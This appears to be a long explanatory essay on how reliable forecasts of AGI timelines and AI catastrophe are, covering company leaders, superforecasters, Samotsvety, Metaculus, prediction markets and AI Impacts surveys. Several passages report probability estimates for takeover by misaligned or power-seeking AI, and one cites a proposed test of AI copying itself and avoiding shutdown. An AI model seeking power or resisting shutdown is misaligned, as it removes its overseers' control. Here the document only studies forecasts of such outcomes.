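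Sceptics have interests as well. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus blames people who predicted imminent AGI for making AI companies rich on an unkept promise. He has argued for years that such projections are badly wrong, so he would have more to lose than an unknown forecaster by suddenly changing his mind.

Having a stake in AI doesn't make a forecaster wrong. Over 2025 and 2026, company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of academics and superforecasters, who had much less at stake. Some leaders also held their views before they had anything to sell. Legg published his date for AGI in 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind. He told TIME that many people then found talk of AGI "completely bonkers", so an early date was more likely to hurt his reputation than to help it.

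Readers can allow for a forecaster's stake in a claim by estimating how likely the forecaster would be to make it if it were false. For example, suppose a reader gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving within two years, and a company head then announces that it will. If the head would say so 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the announcement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the reader's estimate to 27%. Someone with nothing to gain might make the claim just as often when it was true but only 20% of the time when it was false. Their announcement would multiply the odds by 4.5 and raise the estimate to 53%.

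By the same reasoning, claims that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. In September 2026, Legg said it was too early to declare that AGI had arrived, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so. His statement was not wholly disinterested, though, because it also undercut a rival's claim.

Forecasts that could soon be proven wrong are worth more than vague or distant ones. Amodei's prediction about code was wrong, but it was specific enough to check within months. A stated probability also helps. If minimal AGI doesn't arrive before 2028, Legg's 65% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.42, while a forecast made "for sure" scores 1 when it fails. Anthropic has left readers to infer how likely it thinks powerful AI is. Greenblatt found that some of its statements implied a better than even chance and others perhaps one in four.

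Comparing what leaders say with what their companies spend also helps in judging their forecasts. Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power if AGI was imminent. A company might hold back even if it sincerely thought 2027 was the most likely date, because if it bought for 2027 and its powerful AI came in 2029, it would have two years of bills and too few customers to cover them. But if a leader announces a much earlier date and the company's plans stay the same, readers have little reason to change their own forecasts.

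Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. It is unclear how this applies to longer forecasts. If delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, Hassabis's two to three years could mean two to nine years, or late 2028 to 2035. If leaders are typically up to a year late however long the forecast, the range ends in 2030. 80,000 Hours expects progress to come later than leaders predict, but perhaps only by a few years, which is between these two cases.

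## Superforecasters and forecasting teams

Superforecasters have long records of scored forecasts, which company leaders lack, and few of them gain anything from an early or late date for AGI. But very few of those forecasts were about AI, and most looked less than a year ahead.

### How superforecasters are selected

The term "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, mostly geopolitical, such as whether violence in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year its leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams for the following year.

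Roughly 70% of the forecasters who were in the top 2% in their first year reached the top again, according to a review by AI Impacts reposted on the EA Forum. Some must have been lucky the first time, but if luck were the whole explanation, only about 2% would have repeated the result. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up two years in a row, although top scorers usually fall back towards the average.

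The 70% also reflects the help they got. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the project's win to finding talent, training people in probability, putting them in teams, grouping the best together and using new algorithms to combine their forecasts. A superforecaster who fills in a survey alone has the talent and training but lacks the teammates and the combined forecast.

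The 2% line is arbitrary too. *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* points out that nobody has found a gap in ability between people just above it and people just below it.

Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. That is a big advantage, but we can infer little from it about forecasts for 2050 or 2100. Geopolitical events seem fairly predictable up to about two years out and much less so after five or ten.

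### Did they beat analysts with secret information?

Superforecasters owe much of their fame to a report that they did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published the figure in 2013, and people often repeat it as proof that skilled amateurs beat experts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022), a review for the consultancy Arb Research, found that the study usually cited for the figure had made a different comparison.

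The study compared Good Judgment's best method with a prediction market for intelligence analysts on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Good Judgment's error was 34.7% lower. But its forecasts came from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. Its algorithm also gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 100%, while the analysts' market had few trades. When Good Judgment's volunteers used a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% difference may therefore come from the way Good Judgment combined its forecasts.

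It is also unclear how many of the analysts were making forecasts in their own field. One commenter on the review suggested that a specialist in the politics of the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the price of the rouble.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler are executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. In *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community*, they accepted that nobody had compared superforecasters directly with the analysts. They offered indirect evidence that, a year after the study, a market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. This is suggestive, but it combines results from two different years and sets of questions.

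Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. They were nearly certain that good forecasters beat the general public. They thought expertise might matter more in machine learning, and suggested looking for competent researchers in the field who enjoy forecasting. Yagudin co-founded Samotsvety, so he had no obvious reason to play down what forecasters can do. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* later concluded that the best forecasters are at most slightly better than experts. Both reviews are consistent with the XPT, in which the two groups nearly tied across all subjects and experts were ahead on AI.

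### Samotsvety

Yagudin, Lifland and Nuño Sempere began forecasting as a team on Foretell, a site later renamed INFER. They came first in 2020 and 2021. In 2021 their relative score, where lower is better, was −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the second-best team and −0.267 for the site's own professional forecasters.

The members they added include a former public health doctor, a philosopher, a data scientist and a doctoral student in machine learning. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the Good Judgment Open records of 12 members, whose Brier scores were 18 to 37% lower than the median forecaster's. These records are strong evidence of general skill, although most of the questions were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within a year. About five of the 11 people who forecast AI in 2022 had some expertise in it. Lifland, for instance, had researched AI robustness as an undergraduate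 and then worked on applying AI to reasoning at Ought, a research organisation.

In September 2022, after discussing Carlsmith's report, the 11 members answered five questions. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. "The five" refers to the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before joining.

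| Question | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |

On both questions about danger, the five members' odds were about half the whole team's. A reader who worries that effective altruists overrate the danger could reasonably use 14% for takeover, but that isn't an outsider's estimate, because the five had discussed the report with the rest of the team and several became more involved in effective altruism after joining.

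The ranges are more troubling, because these people had similar records and had read or skimmed the same report, yet their highest and lowest answers on takeover were almost 90 percentage points apart. Dropping those two answers makes the combined figure steadier but doesn't resolve the team's disagreement.

Eight members of Samotsvety forecast AGI again in January 2023, at Epoch's request. They defined it as a system that could pass for a well-informed human under questioning by judges trying to expose it. Samotsvety (2023) reported a mean probability of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Individual answers for 2030 ranged from 20 to 40%, and six of the eight forecasters gave at least a 50% chance by 2039. Four months earlier, the team had given only a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. The two questions defined AGI differently, but the team also said it had changed its mind after more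 thought and more time using the latest systems.

Part of the change was in method. Some members had relied heavily on rules such as Laplace's law, which estimates the chance of a first success from the length of the failure so far. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next k years is

k / (n + k + 1).

Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, there had been 66 years of failure by 2022, which gives a 20/87, or 23%, chance of success in the next 20 years. The rule doesn't account for how good AI has become. By January the team was relying more on year-by-year accounts of how AI might progress and what could interrupt it, such as a war over Taiwan, though some members still gave the older methods substantial weight.

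### What other superforecasters expect

Samotsvety's estimates of AI risk are far higher than those of most superforecasters. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median AI expert put these chances at 12% and 3%.

Slower timelines explain some of this difference. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction when organisers asked them to assume AGI or transformative AI by 2070. Without that assumption, they thought rapid change very unlikely. According to Hadshar, who analysed the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median chance of world output growing 15% in a single year by 2070 was 3.75%, while a broad group of experts gave it 16%. Some of the reasoning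 now looks wrong. One team reported the view that the recent rise in spending on AI was "just researchers showing off" and that companies would soon stop.

In a more focused exercise, Good Judgment had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and assign their own probabilities to its six steps. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, funded the work under a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters worked alone in September 2022, then later discussed the questions with others on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith compares their medians with his original probabilities.

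| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can plan and act strategically is possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
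| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technology. Their probabilities for the first three steps multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for his. But they were far more optimistic about what happens once people have such systems. Their probabilities for the last three steps multiply to 0.5%, compared with 25% for his. Combining the superforecasters' view of the technology with Carlsmith's view of the consequences would give a total of about 10%, while the opposite combination would give 0.1%.

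The last step is partly an ethical question about how bad a world run by AI would be, and Carlsmith saw little reason to defer on it. The fifth step matters more, because replacing the superforecasters' estimate for it with his 40% would multiply their total by eight.

Their 1% was also a direct estimate, and multiplying their medians gives only 0.2%. Some individuals were much less consistent. One put the overall risk at 15%, although that person's six answers multiplied to about 0.4%. Lifland thought the format itself lowered estimates. In *Eli’s review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objected that it has people consider how a catastrophe could happen, when they could equally consider how humanity would reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

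Knowing more about AI made no obvious difference to these reviewers' estimates. The ten whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts gave a median overall risk of about 0.15%, compared with a few tenths of a percent for the other 11.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him and he already knew that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried.

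The reviewers also gave a 6% chance of catastrophe from loss of control by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Samotsvety had given 38% on a similar, slightly broader question, and its five less committed members gave 23%. Because skilled generalists differ this much, a reader who trusts them still has to choose which ones to rely on.

### Should their views on AI count at all?

Larsen advised treating superforecasters' views on AI as "basically no update", partly because their benchmark forecasts had been poor. He also thought the title was no better a reason to defer to someone than a perfect score on the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The superforecasters he had talked to relied mainly on base rates, such as how rarely a new technology has caused extinction. Larsen accepted the use of base rates but thought they had chosen the wrong one, because he saw advanced AI as more like the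 arrival of a smarter species.

A former Metaculus employee who had questioned many superforecasters and professional forecasters was harsher, reporting that they often knew almost nothing about the arguments that AI is dangerous and that there was "zero interest in grappling with these arguments". A forecaster who has never considered an argument gives readers almost no information about whether it is right, unlike one who understands and rejects it.

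The best point Larsen's critic made was that nobody has a proven record of forecasting technology, regulation and adoption together. An AI catastrophe would probably also involve a conflict between AI and governments or armies, and AI researchers have no special record of forecasting conflicts. The critic proposed starting from superforecasters' estimates and moving towards specialists' estimates as the specialists prove more accurate. How far to move would depend on how closely the questions the specialists got right relate to the one at hand.

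The critic is right that Larsen's complaint about base rates is circular, since no outcome yet shows whether AI is more like a new species or an ordinary technology. But the objection doesn't apply to the benchmark results, which would count against superforecasters no matter who judged them. Larsen also suspected that superforecasters would do badly on revenue, though he knew of no systematic forecasts. Their forecast of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 did turn out to be far too low.

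The Good Judgment reviews suggest that each side is right about part of the problem. Superforecasters have done badly at predicting AI's abilities, but their low estimates of the chance of catastrophe came mostly from their judgments about later steps, on which specialists have no better record. Those judgments aren't wholly separate from predictions of AI's abilities, because a forecaster who underestimates how capable AI will become may also overestimate how easily people could stop it.

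### Would more study close the gap?

If the forecasts were low because the forecasters didn't know the arguments, studying the arguments should raise their forecasts. The XPT was a poor test of this. One participant said their group barely argued, and Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single subject.

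The project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the sceptics read the main arguments for concern and questioned outside experts on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

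Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the arguments changed people's estimates even less than these figures suggest.

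By the end, both sides could describe each other's case accurately, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain their disagreement. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

The recruitment made agreement less likely, though. An XPT superforecaster already persuaded by the arguments would have given a higher number and could not have joined the sceptics. The project therefore shows that firm sceptics stay sceptical after 80 hours of study, but it is weaker evidence of how a typical superforecaster would respond. Samotsvety's much higher estimates suggest that some skilled generalists do take the arguments seriously.

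The two groups agreed on some surprising points. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human wellbeing.

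The two groups disagreed most about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, thought killing everyone would be very hard, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Like Larsen, the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out many less intelligent species.

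Waiting until 2030 won't resolve much of this disagreement. One of the best short-term tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, on average. But a positive finding would change the sceptics' views considerably. They gave it about a 1% chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe roughly tenfold, to 1%.

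The gap matters less for some decisions than it appears to. Several sceptics considered a 1% risk far too high to accept, and one thought that policies should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

### Where general forecasting skill counts

Readers should give general forecasting skill the least weight on questions about what AI will be able to do. Forecasting the next model's score requires knowing how developers train it and what the test measures, and superforecasters' forecasts on such questions have been too low several times. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the superforecasters in LEAP have recently moved towards expecting a larger effect from AI, so their next forecasts may be better. Until some of those forecasts resolve, readers should prefer specialists with good forecasting scores.

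Forecasting revenue, jobs and adoption takes both specialist and generalist knowledge. Specialists know what the next systems might do, while generalists are more likely to ask how long companies took to adopt earlier technologies. A mixed team makes more sense here than choosing between them, as Good Judgment's Warren Hatch also said in reply to Leech and Yagudin.

Superforecasters deserve the most weight on questions like those in the original tournament, which resolve within about a year and depend on what governments or other institutions will do. Examples include whether a legislature will pass an AI bill by a given date and whether China will blockade Taiwan. AI specialists need an answer to the Taiwan question for their own timelines, because a blockade could cut off the supply of advanced chips. Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 would be about 20% more likely without trouble in Taiwan.

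Few people can say much about whether humanity will lose control of AI by 2070, but the later steps of Carlsmith's argument can be turned into narrower questions that a team of superforecasters could usefully answer. After a serious accident, for example, the team could estimate whether governments will shut down the system responsible within six months.

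## Open platforms and prediction markets

Open platforms take forecasts from anyone, whereas Samotsvety chose most of its members for their past accuracy. The accuracy of a platform's forecasts therefore depends a lot on how it combines individual answers and what it rewards.

### From many forecasts to one number

Metaculus users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a spread of probabilities over possible dates or values. The headline figure, called the community prediction, is a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. In an example from Metaculus, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, the median falls to 50%, although Alex and Cedar have not changed their forecasts. The site hides the community prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't influence everyone else.

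On a prediction market, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can spend 60 cents on a contract that pays $1 if it happens, and expect to make 10 cents. Purchases push the price up until nobody expects enough profit to keep buying. Kalshi is a regulated American exchange, Polymarket runs on cryptocurrency, and Manifold uses play money. One confident trader with a large stake can move a market price a lot but would barely shift a median of 1,800 forecasts.

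Traders on prediction markets make money by spotting wrong prices. Metaculus users earn a Baseline score, which compares their forecasts with a neutral starting point, and a Peer score, which compares them with other users' forecasts. Giving 95% to a near certainty earns Baseline points but hardly any Peer points, because other users also give it about 95%. Metaculus's cash rewards are small. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the human entrants shared $5,000 in a 2026 Metaculus contest won by an AI. The developer of a rival AI had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

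### The AGI question

Metaculus' best-known AI question opened in August 2020. It asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. A single system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges who can send text, images and audio try to expose it as a machine
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions written for people
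- average at least 90% on MMLU
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer to each.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car, so four specialised programs simply wired together would not qualify. The question resolves when a system demonstrates all this, when its developers credibly state that it could, even if no system has built the car, or when the question's author and two AI experts he has chosen decide by majority that a system qualifies.

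Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question but also requires a score of at least 75% on every MMLU subject. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the Metaculus text did not include that condition in March 2026, so Manifold traders have to guess which version will count.

80,000 Hours notes that in 2020, Metaculus users thought this system was about 50 years away. Much of the drop in that estimate since then happened within one year, when the median moved from mid-2057 to October 2031, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. More recent forecasts on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) have moved in both directions.

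| Date of reading | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| Late 2024 | November 2031 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | July 2032 |
| March 2026 | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 |

The July figure may be out of date because it came before METR's November estimate of how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up research.

Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which leaves out the robot task and requires a Turing test, a good score on the mathematics part of the SAT, some language puzzles and the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In December 2024, the median forecast for this question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was 11 December 2026. By July 2026 it had moved later, to September 2027, although AI had made great progress in mathematics. The need for somebody to run all the required tests on one system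 is a likelier reason for the change than a loss of confidence that AI could pass the SAT.

### Was the forecast informative before it moved?

A 26-year fall in the median within one year exaggerates the change in probability, which makes the forecast look worthless. In the earlier forecast, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2057. In late 2024, Metaculus users gave it a 75% chance of arriving by April 2042, so their probability for 2057 had risen from 50% to more than 75%.

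If forecasts are well calibrated, a probability that starts at p will reach a higher value q at most p/q of the time. If it reached q more often, p would have been too low. So a probability of 50% can rise to 75% in up to two cases out of three without anyone having made a mistake.

The question about weakly general AI is a harder test. In February 2021 its median was 2036, and forecasters put half of the probability between 2029 and 2059, which left a 25% chance of arrival before 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). By July 2026 they gave a 75% chance of arrival by November 2029. If forecasts are well calibrated, a probability should rise from 25% to 75% in no more than about one case in three, so early arrival had seemed possible to forecasters in 2021, but the rise was still a surprise. The full range of the 2021 forecast was informative, but the 2036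 median was misleading as a date to plan around.

Large movements in a forecast are still a reason for caution. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that forecasts that moved a lot in the second half of the time a question was open were less accurate overall. A commenter thought this unsurprising, since it mostly means that early and late forecasters disagreed. But a reader who sees the forecast before the question closes doesn't know which group will be right, and should allow for a wider range of outcomes than usual.

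New forecasters may also account for some of the movement. Between February and August 2025, the number of people who had forecast AGI rose by 242 to 1,741, while the median forecast shifted later by more than two years. Newcomers' forecasts are recent, so they get more weight than those of people who have not updated theirs since 2020.

Lifland and Greenblatt became less confident of early AGI during 2025 and more confident in the first half of 2026, and the Metaculus forecast shifted the same way at roughly the same time. Metaculus users probably read the same news and some of the same specialists, so their agreement with Lifland is weaker evidence than 1,800 independent opinions would be.

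### Lifland's objections and the record on AI

Lifland gave Metaculus little weight for two reasons. He thought that it rewarded shallow forecasts on many questions, and that a selected group would probably forecast better than a platform open to anyone.

Metaculus has since replaced the points system he was criticising, but his first objection still partly applies. One of the new leaderboards adds up a person's Baseline scores over all the questions they answer. Metaculus presents this as an advantage, because people who share more accurate predictions get higher scores. But a forecaster can also score more by spending an hour on ten easy questions than on one hard one.

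We can partly test the second objection, because until November 2024 the site also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction" that gave more weight to users with better records. The weighting made little difference on questions that resolved in 2021, where the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107 and the ordinary community prediction had 0.108. In a study on the EA Forum, Metaculus staff compared the two on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 that asked for a number or a date. They scored the number and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the Brier score to a range of answers by averaging it over every question of the form "will the answer be below x?"

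| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numbers and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| No knowledge | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower is better for both scores. Giving more weight to the better forecasters improved scores on yes-or-no questions and made them slightly worse on questions about numbers and dates. The Metaculus Prediction also pushed its answers towards 0 or 100%, so the weighting may not explain all of the difference. This gives some support to Lifland's second objection. The number on the site no longer includes the correction.

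The study was a reply to a claim that Metaculus' AI forecasts were "near chance", based on a Brier score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. It calculates that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 on the study's 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time, because many of the answers were hard to predict. That is a fair response to the claim that the forecasters were guessing. But the "no knowledge" forecaster is easy to beat, especially on numeric questions, where it spreads its probability evenly over the whole range. A trend extrapolation would have been harder to beat. The questions also covered laws, export bans and company strategies, and the study acknowledges that a good record on those doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

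80,000 Hours also worries that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually keen on AI. This is compatible with Lifland's complaint, since people can be keen on AI without having studied it in depth. Forecasters copying each other seems to be less of a problem, as *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found little evidence of herding.

For questions that resolve within a year or two, this record fits the fairly high weight Epoch's staff gave Metaculus better than it fits the low weight Lifland gave it. Lifland was concerned with catastrophes, and on those questions a careless forecaster may never get a bad score.

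### Why distant and catastrophic questions go wrong

Traders prefer contracts that pay out soon. By 28 October 2026, they had traded $6 million on Polymarket's contract on the date of Anthropic's IPO, which was expected the following month, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). Manifold's copy of the AGI question, which closes in 2100, has 23 traders.

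Interest is one reason a prediction market's price can differ from what most people believe. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes a major disaster within ten years, and nearly everyone thinks the chance is 2%. A few enthusiasts offer 30 cents for it. To bet against them, a trader pays 70 cents now and gets $1 in ten years if there is no disaster, a return of about 3.6% a year. A safe account paying 4% would turn the same 70 cents into $1.04, with no risk from the disaster. Nobody takes the bet, so the price stays at 30 cents instead of falling toward 2 cents.

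With an interest rate r, T years to wait and a probability q that traders agree on, the price can sit anywhere between

q / (1 + r)ᵀ and 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)ᵀ

without offering those traders a better return than interest. In the example this range runs from 1.4 to 34 cents. For a contract with only one year to run it is 1.9 to 5.8 cents. Ten-year prices are therefore least reliable for unlikely events, which include most of the AI catastrophes that people want forecasts of. A platform could remove most of the distortion by paying interest on the money it holds.

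Other obstacles to trading have the same effect over shorter periods. In February 2021, Polymarket's price implied a 6% chance that Donald Trump would be president again by the end of March. Astral Codex Ten's author tried to bet against this, but two days later the money still hadn't reached the account.

Traders can profit before the outcome is known by selling when the price of their shares rises. But someone who plans to sell next month is mainly predicting what other traders will think. In 2021, Metaculus similarly asked forecasters whether the odds implied by its own forecast of human-level AI by 2040 would triple within a month, for example by going from 60% to 81.8%. Such questions can be scored quickly, but they reward forecasters for predicting what the crowd will think.

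Forecasters on Metaculus don't tie up any money, but the site awards medals every year, and a forecast about AGI can't count toward a medal until the question resolves.

A market price for human extinction would be meaningless. Nobody who bets on extinction can collect, and anyone who bets against it wins if humanity survives. A trader who thinks extinction is 50% likely therefore has the same reason to bet against it as one who thinks it is 0.1% likely, so the price wouldn't reflect how likely traders think extinction is.

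### What to check before using the number

The first things to check about a platform's forecast are how many people contributed to it and how many of them have forecast recently. Manifold's copy of the AGI question has shown an expected date in 2036, but with 23 traders, a handful of people could change that. The date is also an average, which a long tail of late dates pulls well past the median, so it isn't directly comparable with Metaculus' median.

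The next thing to check is the date of the last real update. Articles from early 2026 give 2033 as the Metaculus forecast for AGI, but within months it was 2030. If a forecast hasn't moved after major news, forecasters may have considered the news and dismissed it, or stopped visiting. Recent comments can help show which.

The resolution criteria are worth reading in full, because the outcome depends on their exact wording. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says the criteria are constantly gamed on prediction markets and Metaculus, at the expense of people who want forecasts. But precise criteria can differ from what most people mean by AGI. Another set of Manifold markets, described in *Forecasting AGI*, defines it as a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can. That is closer to the usual meaning than a list of tests that includes assembling a model Ferrari,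 but someone will have to make a subjective judgment about when a system meets the definition.

Differing definitions of AGI may also explain some odd prices. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) puts Kalshi's price for OpenAI alone reaching AGI by 2030 at 40% in January 2026. That is higher than the chance of roughly a third that Metaculus then gave for any company doing so. The article misdates a Samotsvety forecast by three years, so its figures need checking against the market itself.

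Readers can check a market's liquidity by adding the price of Yes to the price of No. On Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be*, a bet that the company would be worth $2 trillion to $2.25 trillion once cost 11.1 cents, and a bet against it cost 96.8 cents. Buying both cost almost $1.08, but the pair pays exactly $1. Anyone who thought the chance was between 3.2% and 11.1% had no reason to trade, so the 7% that Polymarket displayed could have been off by about four points in either direction without anyone correcting it.

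## Surveys and panels of AI experts

The organisers of a survey choose a group in advance and write to everyone in it, so in principle they can learn what the whole group thinks, whereas platforms and markets collect forecasts only from people who come to them. Lifland nevertheless gave surveys of AI researchers little weight, and Epoch's staff trusted the 2022 survey least of the five forecasts they rated.

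### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It writes to researchers who published the year before at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results, which came out in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered.

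The survey asks about human-level AI in two ways. The last two columns show when the combined forecast gives each version a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | over 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

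According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 2024 survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

Half of the respondents say in how many years a milestone will become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half give the chance that it arrives within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which that average reaches 50%. If three respondents put the chance of arrival by 2047 at 10%, 40% and 100%, the average is 50%, even though two of the three gave a chance below 50%.

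A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of a respondent who thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but whose fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Curves that matched every answer exactly still produced almost the same combined forecast, so the choice of curve matters far less than the wording of the questions.

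### The same event, 69 years apart

The survey uses two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" exists when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that were better at every task should also be better at every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

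In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast for when machines could outperform people in every occupation was 69 years later than the one for every task. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents can't explain the gap. Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities.

| Version | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
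|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 20 | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 70 | 2% |

The typical AI researcher thinks human-level AI within 20 years is as likely as not, fairly unlikely or almost impossible, depending on the question's wording.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two versions differ so much. Only the first tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this difference can't explain much of the gap. Even if a disruption would rule out automation altogether, respondents would need to see about a 93% chance of one within 20 years for the median to fall from 30% to 2%.

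The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. After thinking about the hardest job to automate, they may well have given a later date than people who had only the abstract phrase "every task" to consider.

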